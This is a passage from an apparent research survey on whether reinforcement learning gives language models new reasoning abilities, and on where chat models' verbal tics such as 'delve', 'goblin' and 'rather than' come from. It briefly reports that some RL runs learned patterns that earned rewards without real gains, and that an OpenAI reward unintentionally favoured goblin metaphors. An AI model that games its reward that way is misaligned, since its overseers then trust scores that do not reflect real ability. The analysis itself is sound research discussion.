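Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that the base model sets a ceiling on what RL can achieve. They let base models and their RL-trained versions attempt each problem up to 1,024 times, and counted a problem as solvable if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the RL-trained models were well ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern also held for programming and for problems with images, though the programming runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

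They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it over the course of the run, both on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
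| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A small example shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a test has two problems, the first solvable only by algebra and the second only by listing all the cases. On either problem, the base model tries algebra in 90% of its responses and lists cases in the other 10%. Its algebra is right 20% of the time on the first problem, and its lists are right 10% of the time on the second. It therefore solves the first problem in 18% of attempts and the second in 1%, which gives a pass@1 of 9.5%. In 256 attempts at each problem, it is almost certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%.

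Now suppose that after training, the model tries algebra in 98% of its responses and gets it right 90% of the time. It then solves the first problem in 88% of attempts and the second in 0.2%. Pass@1 rises to 44%, but pass@256 falls to 70%. The model's lists are as accurate as before, but it writes them less often. Pass@256 can therefore fall because a model uses a method less often, without losing the ability to use it. In this example, prefilling the response with "Let's list the cases" would reverse the fall.

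Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In one part of a programming test, however, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that the starting model had not.

Finally, they used perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of each token, to measure how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model. The trained model's responses to two AIME problems were about as predictable as the base model's own most typical ones. This is weak evidence that the base model would have written them, because a few decisive tokens can be very improbable without changing the average much. For example, if the base model gives five tokens in a 1,000-token response a probability of only 0.001 each, they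 raise the perplexity by about 3.5% but make the whole response 10<sup>15</sup> times less probable.

### Objections to the test

Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, which are likely in 1,024 attempts because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues read the successful responses to the hardest problems to check. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, and the RL-trained models had similar figures. Guessing is also very unlikely to pass the tests in programming, where the curves looked the same. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, although six AIME problems are a small sample.

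A more serious objection is that the training reused a small set of problems. With 128 problems in each step, each of the 2,000 training problems came up about 29 times. On problems outside the training set, the first 150 steps produced 82% of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The remaining 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. Much of the loss in pass@256 therefore occurred while the model was being trained repeatedly on the same problems.

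The run also sampled only about 230 responses to each training problem, fewer than the 256 attempts the base model had in the test. If the base model fails a problem 256 times, it will rarely produce a correct response to reward early in training. The model can then learn to solve that problem only by applying what it learns from other problems, which may take longer training or more varied tasks.

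Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that such tests use tasks on which the base model already does well when given many attempts. Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on MATH-500 was 96.2% before reinforcement learning, so training could have raised it by at most 3.8 points. The objection is weaker for the competition problems in the table, almost a third of which the base model left unsolved.

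A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is also far from being able to solve it in practice. Someone would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and would then have to recognise the correct response among thousands of wrong ones. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker does this. Yue and colleagues say they use it to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness. But training that raises the success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten gives users something they didn't have before, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

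### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Critics of the ceiling claim often cite ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual. Its report describes tasks that the starting model failed at every number of samples tested and the trained model solved every time. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) note in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that the gains were on synthetic reasoning tasks where the starting model was weak. ProRL is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only closes the gap between pass@1 and pass@k on problems the model could already solve. But we can't tell from these results how much the model had already learned about such tasks, because nobody outside the company that pretrained it knows exactly what text it was trained on.

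Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this uncertainty by generating all the training data themselves. They invented a grammar with 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into certain short strings and each string can contract back into its letter. For example, "ae" can contract to "c", and "bc" to "a". They pretrained a small model on random chains of expansions and contractions, with each step applying only one rule.

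Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model could succeed only by combining steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" instead of going through "bc". The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

The base model solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest of five levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single steps by about training step 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing methods it had built up rather than finding them by chance each time.

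This result depends on the token limit. The base model lacked the compressed method, but with a higher limit it might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time.

The shortcuts also depended on the pretraining data. When contractions were common and often consecutive, shortcuts appeared early in reinforcement learning. When the researchers kept contractions just as common overall but made them consecutive less often, far fewer shortcuts appeared. The model apparently needed examples of several reductions in a row before it could learn to compress them.

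#### The same test in a language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with arbitrary tokens so that the model couldn't just recall textbook simplifications, then fine-tuned it on examples that removed one operation at a time. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits short enough for that method, but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit.

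The trained model also used a simplification that neither the examples nor the reinforcement learning tasks had required. It replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because the part in brackets is always false. It did this correctly in 7 of the 9 circuits where the rule applied. The model had learned similar rules for other expressions that are always true or always false, so this is a modest extension of a known method. But the model never used an undemonstrated rule before reinforcement learning, so it is hard to describe the change as making an existing response more frequent.

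### Combining known skills

A new ability can be a combination of old ones. A model that does each of three steps correctly 1% of the time will complete all three only about once in a million attempts, so no realistic amount of sampling would show that it can do the whole task. If training on simpler tasks makes each step reliable, the model can then complete all three together.

Yuan and colleagues tested this idea with invented functions that change a string of letters. They first used next-token training to teach a model what each function does, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised, as well as chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Neither next-token training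 on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions produced any of these results. The latter only improved the model's use of individual functions.

The need to practise combining skills may explain some negative results. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each skill above 69%, but models usually failed on problems that required two skills together, which the training had excluded. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a different kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

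Practising combinations isn't always sufficient either. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could solve individual problems in modular arithmetic. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems helped the model a lot when earlier fine-tuning examples had included chains of two, but did not help otherwise.

This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, but the two models may have differed before reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues used a large pretrained model, and Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that it could already have learned something about combining operations from ordinary text. Two-part examples may help by making the first rewarded successes possible.

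### How difficult the training problems should be

Zhang and colleagues investigated when reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities by controlling all three stages of training. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of operations and pretrained models with 100 million weights on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO using problems from one of four ranges, 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a response as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

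On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the researchers used for training. This matches Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability only when pretraining leaves room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

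The model also needs some earlier experience of the subject. In another experiment, the researchers pretrained models on problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied how many simple two-operation problems they included from a second setting, such as teachers in a school. They then applied reinforcement learning to both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models did not learn to solve its harder problems. With 1%, they learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues call this sparse exposure, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million.

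Mid-training can prepare a model for reinforcement learning on harder problems. With the same total compute, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Giving reinforcement learning a small share of the compute after mid-training produced the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a larger share worked better on problems with 15 to 20.

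These conditions explain many of the conflicting results, but they were found in experiments on small models and one kind of synthetic problem. Under them, the "edge of competence" also depends partly on the sampling budget. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach for a short run but might be at the edge for a very long one.

### Preferred and neglected moves in chess

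In chess, researchers can compare the probability of every legal move before and after training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

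On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred. These opposite effects help explain why pass@1 improved steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. The probabilities also changed by different amounts in different positions, which is evidence against a single sharpening rule like the one behind power sampling.

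Tail discovery is weaker evidence of a new ability than its name suggests. A typical chess position has 30 or more legal moves, so a player choosing at random would pick each one about 3% of the time. A move just under the 5% threshold could therefore have been slightly more likely than chance. Even a move with a probability of 1% would appear in about 15% of groups of 16 responses, which is often enough for training to find it. The starting probabilities also come from the fine-tuned model, so they don't show how likely the moves were after pretraining alone.

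#### Predicting the result from pretraining

Shen and colleagues also measured how pretraining affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. Their formula for the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log<sub>10</sub> C − log<sub>10</sub> C<sub>0</sub>).

Here C is the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning, and C<sub>0</sub> is a fixed reference amount. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves, N is the number of weights, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in C. For example, if g were 0.05, using ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning would add five percentage points to the score.

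Models with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, and at the largest compute budget the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (absolute rank correlation of 0.99). Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern across checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Measurements before reinforcement learning also predicted the final results in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, which trained a larger general-purpose language model to play chess.

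The formula applies only while performance is rising steadily, so it can't show where improvement stops. It predicts that the best share of computing to devote to reinforcement learning grows with the total amount available, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. For pass@16, however, extra computing often helped more when used for pretraining. It can therefore make sense to devote a larger share of computing to reinforcement learning even when it adds little to the range of puzzles a model can solve.

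### Starting before pretraining is finished

Reinforcement learning can improve even a barely trained model, which would be surprising if it only sharpened what the model already did well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied it to a 1-billion-weight model at different points in a 50-billion-token pretraining run. After only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of a set of school-level word problems on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18% and also substantially increased pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

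The effect on pass@32 depended on the training that preceded reinforcement learning. When the researchers first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already seen the solutions during fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning only refined them. This can't fully explain the ceiling results, because Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in mathematics and still saw pass@256 fall. Qwen's pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have a similar effect.

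The earliest gains were also unreliable. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a lot and others hardly at all. The main results come from the best of four runs. A good run and a bad one had nearly identical rewards during training, so some models had apparently learned patterns that earned rewards without helping on new problems.

On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning improved the original model by 5 to 10 points but didn't match fine-tuning on worked solutions. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gains from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large did. Reinforcement learning could thus let a weak model solve more problems within 32 attempts, but how many more depended heavily on the pretraining text.

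### What should count as new

Softmax gives every token some probability, so strictly speaking, the base model could write any response that reinforcement learning produces. So could a program that picks tokens at random, though with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens it would write any particular 1,000-token proof only about once in 10<sup>5,399</sup> attempts. If a probability above zero were enough for an ability, even an untrained network would have every ability. The claim that reinforcement learning cannot add abilities would then be trivially true, and it would apply equally to pretraining.

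Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their claim on numbers of attempts that people can afford, such as 128 or 1,024. Any useful definition of a new ability needs a limit of this kind. Three definitions seem workable, and they suit different purposes:

1. An ability is new at a stated budget if the base model fails in n attempts and the trained model succeeds reliably in far fewer. The budget matters because even after 1,024 failures at one problem, the base model's success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

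2. An ability is new relative to filtering if reinforcement learning produces it, but spending the same computing on sampling the base model and fine-tuning it on the correct responses does not. This tests whether it mattered that the model changed while it was generating its own training data.

3. A procedure is new if the trained model applies it correctly to new problems, although no earlier training text contained it and the base model didn't use it. Only researchers who know all of the training data can test this.

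Before applying any of these definitions, we should give the base model a good prompt. An opening as short as "Okay" improved one model's performance on MATH-500 as much as reinforcement learning did, and we shouldn't call an ability new if one word can bring it out. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in their tests, so a better prompt might have put those models even further ahead.

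ProRL's reported successes meet the first definition, at least for the prompts and sample sizes its researchers tried. The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar meet the first and third definitions and come close to meeting the second. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own successful responses. Repeated fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and many of the resulting shortcuts were invalid. It copied every step of a successful response, including mistakes that happened to lead to the right letter, whereas GRPO also learned from failures. Because repeated fine-tuning kept sampling from the updated model, it should have been at least as strong as filtering the original model's responses once.

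By these definitions, the ceiling claim is false as a universal rule. The frequency claim still holds, because even the clearest exceptions to the ceiling claim combined steps that the base model could already perform. No experiment described here shows reinforcement learning adding a basic operation or a piece of knowledge that was missing from all earlier training.

### Reinforcement learning at a larger scale

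Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those of the leading laboratories. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, which applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion weights, 63 billion of which are active for any one token. The same procedure was used on a model with 104 billion weights. The larger model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME and 83.3% on the 2025 exam after 3,600 steps. The smaller one scored 71.7% and 63.5% after 5,200 steps.

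In the trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. If so, studies that compare only the beginning and end of a run can miss the shift between the two.

The early rise has other possible explanations. The reward required a particular answer format, which a base model may at first get wrong. The researchers also doubled the maximum response length every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, and longer responses can let a model solve more problems. The later plateau could mean that the model had reached the limit of its ability or that the test had few unsolved problems left.

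Tang and colleagues conclude that pretrained knowledge sets a "rigid upper bound", and that reinforcement learning can't invent a mathematical concept that was missing from the pretraining data. They did not test this by removing a concept from pretraining. Their results show that the larger base model gained more, which does not establish that its knowledge fixed a limit. The conclusion is still plausible, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models did not learn a setting they had barely seen.

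Tang and colleagues' results also support Yue and colleagues' view that a model can improve more by imitating a stronger model than through its own reinforcement learning. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the 104-billion-weight base model on responses from the larger one, it scored 86.2% on the 2024 AIME, about 15 points more than it had reached through zero-RL. Yue and colleagues had found that a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that a model can gain abilities its base lacked by learning them from a model that already has them.

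The question is mostly unanswered for the leading laboratories' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outsiders can't measure what those models could do before reinforcement learning. Developers have also put a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning since DeepSeek-R1. More computing lets training find rarer successes and build on them over more steps, which should favour new combinations of skills. But it could also mostly make existing skills more reliable, as it did in the later part of the trillion-weight run. For outsiders to tell which has happened, a laboratory would have to publish pass@k for the base model and for checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning, with the same prompt and length limit, on problems written after pretraining ended.

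## Do the verbal habits of chat models come from pretraining?

When a program checks only the final answer, a phrase can spread because it accompanies correct answers or by chance, but nobody judges the phrase itself. Chat models also go through training in which wording matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The chat model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

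A chat model's verbal habits could therefore come from its training text, its judges' tastes, or both. The evidence is uneven. OpenAI has investigated one habit in detail, researchers have counted several others, and some popular explanations come mainly from forum posts.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Use of both words rose further after GPT-5.4, and staff found that the mentions were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, whose instructions asked the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On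 average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many of these mentions as a response without that personality.

The instructions explain some of this, but a reward explains more. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When staff compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. This was unintended. The reward was for playfulness, and it counted creature metaphors as playful.

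The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. This can happen because the same weights produce both kinds of response. If training makes a word five times as likely everywhere, the share of responses containing it might rise from 1% to 5% with the Nerdy instructions and from 0.01% to 0.05% without them.

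The word also spread through fine-tuning data. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, but that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. By then OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the data, but only after GPT-5.5's training had begun. As a stopgap, it told the model in its coding product not to mention goblins.

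This is good evidence that a reward made the word common, because the comparison held the task constant and the word's rise without the instructions followed its rise with them. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, so we can't say how much each route contributed.

The account also doesn't explain why the word was "goblin". Pretraining is the obvious candidate, since the model must have written the word occasionally for the reward to favour it, and fantasy creatures are probably common in playful writing by people who call themselves nerds. Users had noticed the goblins by April 2025, months before the popular blog post that some readers blamed, which nicknamed GPT-5 a "Research Goblin". Even if the word came from the training text, that text can't explain why it became so common in these particular models.

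### "Delve" and the comparison with base models

Most of the words that chat models overuse have no documented origin. The most famous is "delve", which became a mark of ChatGPT's writing. Juzek and Ward, whose study Boggia (2026) discusses in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, found no evidence that the network's design, the sampling method or the raw training text caused the overuse. Their comparisons between models were consistent with a role for RLHF, but Juzek and Ward left the question open.

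Boggia also cites a larger study by Reinhart and colleagues, who compared human and model writing on many grammatical and rhetorical features. Chat models differed more from people than base models did, and the difference did not disappear in larger models. This counts against the simplest form of inheritance, in which pretraining alone determines how often a model uses a word, because base and chat models would then use it about equally often. The result is compatible with amplification, where the base model uses a word about as often as people do and later training increases that rate.

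How quickly verbal habits change also suggests that they come from later training. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 articles written by people with 90,000 written by nine models on the same topics, and looked for words and phrases that the models overused. About 65% of these were specific to one family of models. Two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, shared only 45% of the words and phrases they overused. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

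A developer's collection of web text probably changes less between versions than the models' verbal habits do. But mid-training data and synthetic text can change quickly, so the turnover in habits doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the cause. Developers may also suppress habits that people complain about. Eleven well-known signs of AI writing became 21% to 50% weaker across the model families, while new ones took their place.

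Measuring these habits is also getting harder because people seem to pick them up. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports Hiromu Yakura's finding that "delve", "meticulous" and other words typical of ChatGPT became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Juzek warns that it is very hard to prove where a speaker got a word. But if people do copy the models, a base model trained on recent text could use "delve" often because of an earlier model's post-training.

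### Raters' preference for familiar text

One theory describes how RLHF could amplify whatever the base model already finds likely. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the same tendency in raters typicality bias. They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r<sub>true</sub>(x, y) + α log π<sub>0</sub>(y | x) + ε(x),

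where r<sub>true</sub> is how useful the response is, π<sub>0</sub>(y | x) is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. The number α measures the bias. If it is positive, raters give higher scores to more predictable text of equal usefulness.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(y | x)<sup>γ</sup> · exp(r<sub>true</sub>(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

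Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the base model tells the first twice as often as the second. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, then γ = 4, and the trained model tells the first joke 16 times as often as the second. Power sampling produces the same sharpening, but here it comes from the raters.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses, matched by prompt and correctness rating, and found that raters tended to judge the more predictable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

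Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, though, and base models may assign higher probability to clear writing. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text could therefore reflect the quality of the writing. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much a real model will sharpen.

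The method that gives the paper its title shows that the chat model keeps much of the base model's variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it said California about 95% of the time. When they asked for several states with a probability for each, the probabilities closely matched how often the names occur in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. New York was the most frequent state in that collection, so sharpening these counts would not have produced California, though a base model's answer to the question need not follow raw word counts.

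#### What typicality bias can't explain

Sharpening makes the base model's most likely wording more common and the alternatives rarer. If the base model is more likely to write "look at" than an equally useful "delve into", typicality bias makes "delve" rarer. Typicality bias could still promote "delve" in contexts where it was already the most likely word, such as the introduction to a formal essay, but it is a poor explanation for frequent mentions of goblins.

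*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) also gives evidence that typicality bias can't be the only preference that shapes these models. It found that the writing of leading models contains more rare word sequences than paraphrases of the same text, and more constructions that are known to slow readers down, such as nouns turned into verbs and relative clauses without "that". Raters who simply liked easy, familiar text should have pushed models in the opposite direction. Typicality bias can still play a part, because a response can be predictable for a given prompt and still contain phrases that are rare in the language as a whole.

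The loss of variety in models' output also seems to come from one stage of training. Preference training has tended to reduce variety, whereas *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can increase or reduce it, depending on the model and the data.

### "It's not X, it's Y"

Many people recognise AI writing by sentences that reject one description in favour of another. The construction is far older than language models. In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (*The Atlantic*, 2026), Oremus finds it repeatedly in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, for example in "I come to bury Caesar, not to praise him". Every base model's training data therefore contains it many times. People disagree about why chat models use it so much.

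Boggia says models overuse the construction because it is popular in advertising copy and motivational posts, which fill the web, and because raters like confident, emphatic answers. Boggia has not measured either effect. Models may also copy the construction from each other, since later models learn from web pages and synthetic data that earlier ones generated. That could explain how the habit persists and spreads between companies, but not how the first model came to overuse it.

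#### How much more do models use it than people?

If models only imitated their training text, they should use forms such as "not X, but Y" and "Not X. Y" about as often as people do in the same kind of writing. Boggia tested this by counting these forms per 10,000 words in text from three sizes of Claude model.

| Kind of writing | People | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
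| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Promotional text | not measured | 26.4 |

The models used it about twice as often as people did in speeches and much less often in informal answers. With seven comparisons and small samples, neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

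The counting program's errors are a bigger problem. In a check on Italian text, 82% of the passages it flagged in model writing were real examples of the construction, compared with 17% in human writing, where "but" usually has an ordinary meaning. If the English version made similar errors, the models' rate in speeches would be about 11 times the human rate, and most of the difference in informal answers would disappear. The table may therefore understate how much the models overuse the construction.

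Druck's much larger comparison found that GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, including "rather than" and "not just", about 12 times as often as people writing articles on the same topics. That rules out simple imitation of human articles. The habit could still come indirectly from pretraining if later training makes a model write everything a little like advertising copy, and these phrases come with the style. Testing that idea requires a human rate for promotional writing, which is missing from Boggia's table.

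#### What raters and reward models prefer

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied a closely related phrase, "rather than", in research papers on language technology. The phrase was about seven times as common in 2026 as in 2019. To find out why, they looked at four public datasets of preferences between pairs of responses. After controlling for length, they found that responses containing "rather than" had 1.37 times the odds of being chosen by human raters in one dataset and 1.24 times the odds in another. The odds ratio was 1.09 for GPT-4o's choices and 0.99, or no effect, for GPT-4's.

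A small preference for a phrase can make it much more common. In the standard model of preferences, the odds that a rater chooses one response over another are exp(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>), where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are their rewards. A phrase that multiplies these odds by 1.24 therefore adds ln 1.24, or about 0.22, to the reward. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the phrase's odds of appearing rise by a factor of 1.24<sup>10</sup>, or about 8.6, so a phrase that appeared in 10% of responses would appear in 49%. With β = 1, it would appear in only 12%. This assumes that raters like the phrase itself, but responses that contain it may also be better in other ways.

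Zamaraeva and colleagues addressed that problem by giving four reward models different versions of the same sentence. All four scored the original higher than a version without its "rather than" clause. Much of the gain came from the extra text, since a neutral clause of the same length produced between 54% and 70% of it. But the original scored higher than the version with the neutral clause in every case. Each sentence had only one substitute clause, so the rest of the gain could come from the contrast or from the content of the rejected alternative.

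#### Models at different stages of training

These results show that preference training could promote the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues also looked for signs that it does by asking models to write papers from the titles and abstracts of real 2019 papers. The table shows how often "rather than" appeared in the first drafts. The Tülu and Claude rows use a smaller set of papers than the others.

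| Author | "Rather than" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| The original human authors | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 |
| Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning on examples | 0.04 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 0.04 |

Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The preferences in its training data slightly favoured "rather than", but neither DPO nor RLVR clearly made the phrase more common. This evidence is weak, because the model wrote short papers and used the phrase only about 20 to 25 times at each stage. GPT-4o, which also went through preference training, used it no more than people did. So preference training in general doesn't produce the habit. Something in the data or rewards of newer commercial models probably does, but outsiders can't inspect either.

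No one has yet compared a commercial chat model with its own base model. So we can't tell whether GPT-6 Sol's base model already wrote "rather than" more often than people do, for instance because its pretraining data included text from other models.

The habit may also be more general than any one phrase. When GPT-6 Sol revised the drafts after a reviewer criticised them, "rather than" became slightly less common, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words. Revised papers from both GPT-6 Sol and Claude also contained more disclaimers of stronger claims, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that naming a claim and then declining to make it is an easy way to appear careful, and that raters who see one response at a time don't notice how tiresome it becomes.

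How easily a habit can be removed is weak evidence of where it came from. Boggia fine-tuned a small Qwen chat model on 797 plainly worded responses in Italian, and the construction fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. An earlier attempt with DPO on 570 pairs had made it slightly more common, although the model had learned to rank the training pairs correctly. Preference training against a phrase therefore doesn't always reduce its use.

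### Claude's "honest" and "genuinely"

Users of Anthropic's Claude models often complain about the words "honest", "honestly" and "genuinely". The evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes mainly from forum users, who report that Claude Opus keeps using "genuinely" despite instructions not to in the chat version. Druck lists "is genuinely" among the phrases that are more common in AI writing than in human writing, but no published study has followed these words through training. There are at least four explanations, all of them conjectures.

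In the inheritance explanation, phrases such as "honestly" and "to be honest" are cues, like "Okay". People may tend to write them before a candid or accurate statement. If so, a model that writes one would be more likely to be candid in what follows, and training that rewards candid and accurate answers would make these phrases common.

The mechanism is real, but nobody has shown that it applies to these words. People also write "honestly" before complaints, guesses and sales pitches. A word's meaning is a poor guide to its effect, as Zhou and colleagues found when "I'm certain it's" made GPT-3 less accurate than a hedge did. Position matters too, because a cue can only affect the text after it. In the experiments with "Okay", the word helped at the start of a response but did harm later on. "Genuinely" often appears mid-sentence, before an adjective.

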